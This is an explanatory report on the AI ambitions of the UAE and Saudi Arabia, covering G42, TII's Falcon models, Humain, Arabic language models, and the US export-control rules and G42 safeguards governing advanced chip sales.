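# Gulf state AI ambitions: the UAE's G42 and Falcon, and Saudi Arabia's Humain

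## Who runs the Gulf's AI programmes, and why do they need Washington's permission?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are neighbouring monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that grew rich by exporting oil. Both now want to become AI powers. They are using their sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's surplus income, to pay for data centres, AI models and stakes in foreign AI companies. They can also offer builders plentiful energy and open land. But neither country makes the processors their data centres need. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of these chips, and the US government controls who abroad may buy them, so every large purchase needs some form of consent from the US Commerce Department.

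### Abu Dhabi: G42, Core42, MGX and TII

Most of the UAE's AI work is based in Abu Dhabi, the emirate with nearly all of the country's oil. Its main AI company, G42, started in 2018. It runs data centres and cloud services, builds models and sells AI software to governments and businesses. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) says he oversees sovereign wealth, AI investment, national security and the relationship with the United States. Peng Xiao, the chief executive, spoke for G42 in July 2026 when it joined a group set up by Nvidia, as Combs reported in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026).

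G42's investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, the American private-equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which bought a minority stake in 2024 as part of a wider bargain with Washington. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. One reason is money, and another is that G42's right to buy advanced chips without a licence expires in April 2027. Becoming an American company is one way to keep that right.

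G42's subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing. MGX is a separate investment firm, which Mubadala and G42 helped found in 2024 and which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. It buys stakes in AI companies and infrastructure around the world. According to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is a research institute with several hundred scientists and engineers. The Abu Dhabi government funds it through its Advanced Technology Research Council. TII has no shareholders and does not need to turn a profit, which helps explain why it could give most of its models away.

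### Riyadh: Humain

Saudi Arabia has put most of its effort into one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025 as a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's roughly $900 billion sovereign fund, and he chairs both. *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), the launch announcement issued on the fund's behalf, describes a company that will operate and invest across the whole AI business, from data centres to finished applications, and combine various existing data-centre projects. PIF later moved another of its holdings, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain (Gulf News, *Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF's AI company HUMAIN*). The chief executive is Tareq Amin, who previously ran the digital arm of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company.

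Aramco now owns 49% of Humain, and PIF keeps 51%. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) dates the original agreement to October 2025 and its completion to the start of November 2026. In return for its stake, Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other digital assets. The deal is more a transfer within the state than a sale, because the Saudi government and PIF together own about 97% of Aramco. Private investors' indirect share of Humain is therefore little more than 1%.

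Humain may later raise money from outside investors. Amin has said he wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Hancock quotes Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, who points out that PIF has told its companies to draw less on the state. Davis adds that a 2029 listing would bring in public investors before most of the construction money is spent.

Formally, several bodies run the AI programme in Abu Dhabi and one runs it in Riyadh, but a senior member of the ruling family chairs the main company in each. An American official weighing a chip sale therefore cannot easily separate the buyer from its government. That can speed up a deal, since one conversation may settle it, but any doubts about the government's ties to other countries also apply to the company.

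### What the governments say they want

Both countries' AI plans aim first to bring in income beyond oil. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, then launched its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031. The strategy's eight objectives include building the country's reputation as a place for AI business and using AI in sectors such as energy, logistics and healthcare. The government has forecast that it will add up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in growth. Saudi Arabia's AI plans fall under Vision 2030, the crown prince's 2016 programme for diversifying the economy. The kingdom's 2020 National Strategy for Data and AI sets more specific targets for 2030: a place among the top 15 countries in AI, 20,000 specialists, and 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment.

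These are statements of intent, and some of the evidence presented with them is weaker than it looks. PIF's launch announcement for Humain cites a 2024 index that ranked Saudi Arabia first globally for "government AI strategy". That ranking measures planning, not how many chips or researchers the country has.

A second aim is AI that works well in Arabic, which has some 400 million speakers but a disproportionately small share of the web's text. PIF promised at Humain's launch that the company would offer one of the world's most powerful Arabic language models, meaning ALLaM, and TII has made Arabic versions of Falcon.

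Exporting computing has become a more prominent goal since those first strategies. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reprints a press release in which PIF and Aramco say Humain aims to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI. A data centre in Saudi Arabia can serve a customer in Europe or India over a cable, so the kingdom would in effect be selling its energy as computation. Amin is trying to create some of the demand himself through Humain's planned venture fund, which will invest only in companies that agree to run part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to set up a workforce in the country.

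The fourth aim, good standing with Washington, gets little space in either AI strategy, but it is easy to see in how the governments act. PIF's public-relations firm opened its email announcing Humain by mentioning President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia that week. The UAE signed a technology cooperation deal with the United States the same month. Good standing also matters for exports, because a country that wants to sell computing to the world has to ask for far more chips than the modest number its own ministries and hospitals need, and has to satisfy the Americans about who the customers will be.

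### What "sovereign" can mean

Officials and companies in both countries describe much of this as sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or skills that a state fully or partly controls. The term covers three different kinds of control, and a country can have one without the others.

The model is the easiest part of an AI programme for a government to control. A government that trains a model, or downloads an open-weight one (a model whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run), has a copy that no foreign supplier can switch off. It can also adapt the model to its own language and laws. Abu Dhabi has had this control since the first Falcon models, and Riyadh has it with ALLaM. But models become outdated quickly, and training the next one takes new computing power.

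Owning the data centre keeps sensitive records in the country, under its courts, and lets the owner decide whose work runs first. But ownership can be partial. An American cloud company may run machines in a building that a Gulf company owns, or the Gulf company may own the machines and rent them to Americans. Either way, the state gains some of these benefits, though fewer than "sovereign" implies.

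Neither country controls its supply of chips. Chips already installed will keep working if relations with Washington worsen, but they fall behind newer ones within a few years, and any expansion needs more of them. Buying Nvidia chips through a third country would not solve this, because of how the American rules work.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. The seller normally applies for the licence, and BIS can attach conditions on where the chips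 go, who may use them and how the owner must guard them.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the chip. BIS grades processors by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The H100 is well over the threshold for export controls, as are all its successors, including the GB300 processors that both G42 and Humain have received approval to buy.

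BIS next considers the destination, sorting countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 is for close American partners, D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and D:4 is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Finally, BIS considers who will use the product and for what, so a sale to a friendly country can still need a licence if the buyer's parent company is Chinese.

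American law applies to these chips even though most of them are made in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for advanced computing chips this claim still covers destinations worldwide.

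### From the 2023 rule to the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, targeting China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to country groups D:1 and D:4 from 17 November 2023. The purpose was to close loopholes in the China rules, according to the trade-law summary *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, a list that existed because of concerns about missiles, so they now needed US permission to buy the restricted chips.

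The Biden administration tried to replace this with a worldwide system in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers. A small group of allies could buy chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Every other country, including both Gulf states, faced a ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That many H100s would draw something like 70 megawatts (MW) with their servers and cooling, while Humain alone plans 3 gigawatts (GW), or 3,000 MW, by 2030. Data-centre operators that passed a security review could exceed the ceiling, so plans on the Gulf scale would have depended on passing one.

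The ceiling never applied. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS dropped it on 13 May, calling its requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. Humain had launched on 12 May.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences after the May 2025 decision. BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide system but kept enforcing the older licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* confirms. The decision did remove the published limit on how many chips each country could have, so the amount became a matter for negotiation. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into group A:5 and let a short list of approved entities, including G42 and Core42, receive chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia still has no such status.

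The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster describes confusion over which parts of it still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The same document closed a gap that matters to anyone hoping to export computing. The law-firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had not counted renting out computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore legally use them in someone else's data centre. Chips now need a licence to go into any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million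 TPP. That is about 750 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence, although there is an exception for systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

G42's approved status does not lift the new remote-access requirement. When BIS granted that status in July, it specified that approval does not override the separate controls on end users and end uses, which include this requirement.

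## How good are Falcon and the other Gulf models?

TII began training the first Falcon models in December 2022, almost a year before American chip controls reached the Gulf. For a few months in 2023 they were among the best models anyone could download. Falcon has since become a line of small, efficient models that do well for their size but are far behind the strongest open-weight models. Abu Dhabi has two other model families, Jais and K2, and Riyadh has ALLaM. Most published comparisons come from the models' own makers.

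### RefinedWeb: cleaning the web instead of choosing sources

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In 2023 most developers thought web pages alone were too low in quality, so they mixed in curated collections of books, technical papers and selected conversations. Curation takes a lot of work, and each source yields a limited amount of text. TII and its French partner LightOn wanted trillions of tokens, so they tried to make web pages as useful as the curated collections by cleaning them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps.

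Falcon's developers took its web training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains to remove fraudulent and adult sites, software to extract the main text of each page, and a classifier to keep only the English. About 48% of the documents remained. Further rules discarded spam and pages with repetitive text, and deleted stray lines such as "like" counts, leaving 23% of the original documents.

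The last stage removed duplicates, much more strictly than earlier projects had. The software computed 9,000 numerical fingerprints for each document from the short word sequences in it. Two documents that share many fingerprints are probably near-copies, such as the same legal notice with a different company's name. A second pass cut any run of more than 50 tokens that exactly matched text elsewhere. Together, the stages removed nearly 90% of the original documents but still left about five trillion tokens.

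To test the result, the team trained models that differed only in their training text. Each had about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 27 billion tokens. The model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 56.2% across six tasks, compared with 53.4% for the one trained on The Pile, then the most popular public curated collection. The model trained on unfiltered web text scored 52.7%, and the one trained on filtered text that still contained duplicates scored 54.3%. At 3 billion parameters, the RefinedWeb model scored 59.8% and the Pile model scored 57.9%.

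This is good evidence for cleaning, but weaker evidence against curation. Duplicates made up about 45% of The Pile. When Penedo and colleagues put The Pile through their own filters and deduplication, its score rose to 55.2%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap. The six tasks also left out programming, where training on ordinary web pages later proved a weakness.

### Falcon-180B and the compute behind it

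TII trained three models mainly on this text, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Falcon-40B and then Falcon-180B led the public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face has since retired that ranking. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) called Falcon-180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

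Falcon-180B almost equalled PaLM-2 Large on a set of older language tasks, averaging 77.1 against 77.5. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, it scored 70.6%, barely above the 70.0% of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and far below GPT-4's 86.5%. Only 3% of its training text was code, and it scored 35.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

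The scores also depended heavily on how the team wrote the prompts. Falcon-180B's score on one set of science questions rose from 63.7% to 83.5% when the prompt listed the possible answers. For this reason, Almazrouei and colleagues tried to match each rival's set-up, but many developers had not published theirs.

Falcon-180B was a large project for its time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, that gives

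6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 petaflop-days, which comes to the same number (a petaflop-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second). Training ran on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, so even the model that made Abu Dhabi known in AI relied on an American company's machines.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, some 130 times as many as Falcon-180B. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more still. TII's training runs have not grown in the same way. Falcon-H1-34B, the largest model in its 2025 series, has 33.6 billion parameters and trained on about 18 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Falcon-180B.

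Lack of compute does not fully explain why Falcon fell behind, though. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It was a leading open-weight model when it came out, yet TII had already used that much compute in 2023.

### The turn to small hybrid models

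Falcon-180B was awkward to use because it typically needed a server with eight high-end chips. Almazrouei and colleagues recommended training future models on far more text, since longer training, unlike a bigger model, doesn't raise the cost of each use. TII took this advice. It also adopted "state-space" models, which it had avoided in 2023 as unproven at scale. In 2024 it released Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model built entirely that way, and in 2025 it released Falcon-H1, which combined the state-space design with the one TII had used in 2023.

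Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model must keep data about every earlier token in memory. *M1*, a paper on a similar hybrid developed outside TII, attributes ordinary models' difficulty with very long texts to these computing and memory demands. A state-space layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. The work per token stays constant, but the summary loses some detail, so the layer is worse than attention at retrieving an exact name or figure from many pages back.

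Each block of Falcon-H1 feeds the same input to an attention part and a state-space part in parallel, then joins their outputs. *Falcon-H1* (2025) reports tests of 21 ways to divide capacity in a model of about 1.2 billion parameters. The best gave only an eighth of the capacity to attention. The Technology Innovation Institute also found that adding layers improved performance most but made the model somewhat slower. It therefore made two versions of its 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with 24 layers and one with 66.

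Falcon-H1-7B's published dimensions imply that its attention part needs about 45 kilobytes of memory per token if each stored number takes 16 bits, or roughly 12 gigabytes at the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens. The state-space part needs about 70 megabytes regardless of the text's length. The hybrid still uses more memory as a text grows, but much less than it would if it used only attention.

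*Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model produced text 20% to 100% faster than Qwen3-8B, a conventional model of similar size from China's Alibaba, on the same type of Nvidia chip. The advantage appeared with long answers of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and many simultaneous requests, so a user who sends one short question at a time should expect a smaller speedup.

### Falcon against its rivals in 2026

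Falcon-H1R-7B, released in January 2026, is a version of Falcon-H1-7B that works through a problem at length before it answers. TII first trained it on 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions written by another AI model, and then rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems. The first stage accounted for most of the improvement. Both stages ran on just 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

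Chaabane and colleagues compared the model with larger ones, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B:

| Test (% correct) | Falcon-H1R-7B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.1 | 71.0 | 84.4 |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad mathematics) | 36.3 | 21.3 | 26.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 68.6 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 72.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
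| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service using tools) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 60.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (tasks on a computer's command line) | 4.9 | 2.8 | 9.9 |

TII produced all these scores itself except GPT-OSS-20B's last two, which come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Falcon's mathematics results are impressive for its size, but its general knowledge scores are ordinary and it is weak on tasks that require a series of actions. The size comparison also makes Falcon look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-OSS-20B uses fewer than 4 billion of its parameters for each token and so can be cheaper to run than its name suggests.

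Generating long answers with little compute makes it more practical to attempt a problem many times. Chaabane and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 512 times, stopped the attempts in which the model showed low confidence, and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 this way and generated 95 million tokens, compared with 86.7% and 175 million tokens for Qwen3-32B.

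None of the models in this comparison was among the leading open-weight models, even in January 2026. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest Falcon-H1. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are mostly Chinese and can carry out long tasks with tools, which is Falcon-H1R's weakest area. Falcon is therefore a reasonable choice for a ministry or company that wants to run a capable model on its own modest hardware, but it is not a substitute for the best open or closed models.

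### Licences, and how open "open" is

Anyone can download the main Falcon models, but the licence terms have changed from one release to the next. TII released Falcon-40B in May 2023 with a royalty on large commercial users. Within days it dropped the royalty and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Falcon-7B has the same terms. Falcon-180B came with a more restrictive "responsible use" licence, under which a company needs TII's permission to offer the model as a hosted service.

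The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) releases Falcon-H1 under its own Falcon-LLM License, which is based on Apache 2.0 but adds an acceptable-use policy. TII's *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B* confirms that Falcon-H1R has the same licence. TII calls the Falcon-H1 terms "permissive" and "open-source". They are permissive for most businesses, but they do not meet the usual definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to rule out particular uses.

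Outsiders also cannot retrace how TII trained these models. It published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the whole.

Abu Dhabi's K2 models come from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed university, and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2026 IFM released six models, called K2 Horizon, with their training data and code, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models* (2026), a story carried by The Express Tribune. One of them can run on a watch, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. Publishing the data lets other researchers check what a model learned from. It also lets Abu Dhabi show that it can build a model from scratch, which matters because an earlier K2 model, K2 Think, started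 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

### Arabic: Falcon, ALLaM and Jais

Arabic gives Gulf developers their best chance to offer something that American and Chinese companies do not. Written Arabic mostly follows a formal standard, but people speak dialects that differ in vocabulary and grammar, and the web has comparatively little text in those dialects.

G42's subsidiary Inception developed Jais, an early attempt from 2023, with the same Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. They had so little Arabic text that they trained the first version, which had 13 billion parameters, on more than twice as much English as Arabic. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, started ALLaM before Humain existed. Humain now develops it, and in August 2025 launched Humain Chat, a chatbot that runs on a version with 34 billion parameters.

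TII built its first Arabic Falcon in 2025 by adapting an existing model, Falcon3-7B. In *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues write that they used only native data, to better capture the language and culture. According to TII's *Falcon Arabic* page, the training data totalled 600 billion tokens of Arabic, multilingual and technical text. In January 2026 TII replaced this model with Falcon-H1-Arabic, which uses the hybrid design, was trained on more dialect text and comes in three sizes.

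*Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), reports that the model's 3-, 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions scored about 62%, 72% and 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a broad set of language tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version beat ALLaM-7B, Qatar's Fanar-9B and Qwen3-8B, and the largest beat Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has twice as many parameters. In *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, TII's Hakim Hacid credits the hybrid design, better data and wider dialect coverage. TII changed all of these together, so it is unclear from the scores how much each one helped.

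TII ran these tests too, using different software from the leaderboard's. It says this difference usually shifts a score by less than a point. TII seems to have treated ALLaM fairly, since it tested a newer release than the one on the leaderboard and reported a higher score for it. But the ALLaM model it names has 7 billion parameters, and Humain Chat runs on a much larger version, so the results do not show whether Abu Dhabi or Riyadh has the better Arabic model.

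Arabic models still struggle with dialects and local culture. On science and mathematics questions originally written in Arabic, Falcon-H1-Arabic scored about 82% at its smallest size and 96% at its largest. On AraDice, which tests dialects and local culture, the 7-billion-parameter version scored in the mid-50s, while the largest, almost five times bigger, scored about 53%. This suggests that the models are limited by a shortage of dialect text rather than by their capacity.

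TII has since turned to a single dialect. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that it launched three models on 7 October 2026. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents one of them, also called Falcon-Emirati, as a model for Emirati dialect and culture. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) announced a speech-recognition model the same day.

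## Why did Washington fear a leak to China, and what did G42 concede?

TII trained Falcon-180B on rented American machines, but G42 wants to run hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips in Abu Dhabi. The main obstacle has been its past business with China. US officials feared three kinds of leak. The first is diversion, in which someone physically passes controlled chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. The second is remote access, in which a Chinese customer uses the chips over a network. The third is a transfer of know-how, such as the trained parameters of an American model or engineering knowledge that G42 gained from a partner. G42 has made several concessions since 2023, but they protect against some of these leaks better than others.

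### The evidence on G42's Chinese ties

Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US export restrictions, supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. Fortune reported in December 2023 that G42 also did business with the Chinese genetics company BGI Genomics and held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

It is less clear whether these ties did any harm. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence that China might be using the company for espionage. They feared that China could obtain advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data, which Covid tests might have exposed. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Fortune that no sensitive information leaked from its data centres. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, asked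 the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied links to the Chinese state or military.

G42 said it would give up its Chinese investments, but how far they really moved is disputed. In 2024 Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm with links to Sheikh Tahnoon, took over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* cites reporting that this was an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing.

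The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence under President Biden had concluded that technology from G42 helped China improve its missiles. Senate Banking Democrats describe this as American technology, whereas the newspaper's headline called it "UAE technology". The difference matters because US export controls would not necessarily cover something G42 had developed itself.

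A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, cites a Wall Street Journal report about intercepted communications. The report said China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. This is evidence of China's aims, but it does not show what G42 agreed to. None of the underlying intelligence is public, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it is.

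### From Huawei to Microsoft

G42's first concession was to remove its Chinese hardware. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Huawei equipment because it could not "work with both sides". He also gave a commercial reason, saying Chinese companies were not leaders in AI.

The second came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says G42 also moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. That is a stronger safeguard than a promise from G42 alone, although the agreement's full terms are not public.

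G42 also tightened security in its own buildings. It told Semafor that it designed its measures to exceed the conditions of its export licences (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). The data centres use only Western hardware. Their computing systems are physically separate from the systems that run the cameras and cooling, so a hacker who breaks into one cannot easily reach the other. G42 screens workers and customers, and it does not let Chinese nationals work there. It also watches for unusual computing patterns that might show a customer is training a very large model.

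Even after these steps, the United States left G42 out when it approved chips for American companies operating in the UAE in October 2025. Semafor noted that G42 had few improvements left to offer, since its procedures already met industry standards. The Commerce Department approved G42's first large purchase in November.

### Letting Washington watch

In February 2026 G42 offered to let American officials monitor its chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the plan to a House committee (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 would track the chips cryptographically, presumably by having each one prove its identity with a secret key, and would verify who was using its clusters. The results would go into a "common operating picture", a shared view that American policymakers could check for improper access. Helberg said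 the plan was voluntary and might become a model for other companies.

However, G42 had announced only an intention to create the common operating picture. In April, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But the department described another part of G42's safeguards, the Regulated Technology Environment, as already operational.

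Senate Banking Democrats object that the plan lets G42 help write the standards by which Washington will judge it. The concern is fair, but it would matter less if American officials could check the raw data themselves. Helberg's testimony suggests they could, though he was describing something G42 had yet to build.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

BIS eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE on 10 July 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register, keeps the general licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of approved entities. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.

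| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Expiry or condition |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None stated |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | Can apply to join the list |
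| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Yes | No equivalent list |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or organisations that receive government grants. The rule does not name TII, so its approval depends on whether BIS considers it part of an agency. G42 and Core42 can buy advanced chips without a licence, but they cannot use the wider exception that lets government agencies and the American companies receive certain military and other sensitive goods.

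BIS justified the change by pointing to military cooperation against Iran, including Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. An American export control officer works in the country to help monitor trade.

### Must G42 become American?

The rule requires G42 and Core42 to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. It does not specify whether that depends on a company's headquarters or its owners. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets the condition as referring to headquarters. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42.

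The two readings differ in how much G42 would concede. G42 could open a head office in the United States while its present owners kept control. Selling a majority stake would be a much bigger concession, especially for a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Bloomberg's September 2026 report on G42's exploratory talks mentioned both an American majority shareholder and a new American corporate entity as options. G42 declined to comment and had announced no decision by early December.

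G42 could still get chips if it missed the deadline. It could ask BIS to renew its approval, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. It could also seek ordinary licences, as it did before July. But a data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and lenders will be wary of a project whose chip supply depends on another decision in Washington.

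### The November rule and remote access

G42's earlier licences could limit who used its chips. Just Security therefore warned in July that selling chips without licences would remove the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE.

The remote-access rule of 19 November, which also binds G42, restored part of that protection. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 200 of the newer Blackwell processors used in GB300 systems, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-processor racks. Each of these Blackwell processors can perform about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000.

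A Chinese company could still train smaller models or adapt existing ones below this limit, but training a leading model would be impractical. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s could repeat Falcon-180B's training in about five months. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take more than 50 years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation it required.

The rule also tries to prevent some workarounds. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network as if they were one site, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale.

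The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications for these licences case by case, so approval is possible. But it says it may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, by restricting imports from them or downgrading their export-control status. The UAE could in principle lose the position it gained in July. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the policy had backing well beyond the office that normally handles export licences.

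### Which leaks can the safeguards stop?

Diversion is probably the easiest leak to detect once chips have been installed. G42's clusters are large, fixed and expensive, and an inspector can count the servers. Tracking and the export control officer's work would make a missing chip easier to spot. The risk is higher before installation, while equipment passes through ports and warehouses. Warren's letter describes the UAE as a long-standing transshipment hub, where traders have redirected controlled goods to China and other parts of the Middle East.

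Removing Huawei equipment does little to prevent remote access, because a Chinese customer can rent American hardware just as easily. Checks on customers' identities and owners matter more. An operator has to find out who ultimately owns the company signing the contract, since the November rule also covers businesses outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. G42's monitoring of computing patterns may help to reveal an unusually large training run, but it cannot by itself show who will receive the finished model.

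Know-how is the hardest thing to protect. Removing Huawei hardware reduces the risk of a backdoor into G42's systems, and Microsoft's audit rights and staff screening may discourage misuse, but none of these measures can recover knowledge that someone has already passed on. Counting G42's chips would also not have detected the transfer that the Financial Times described.

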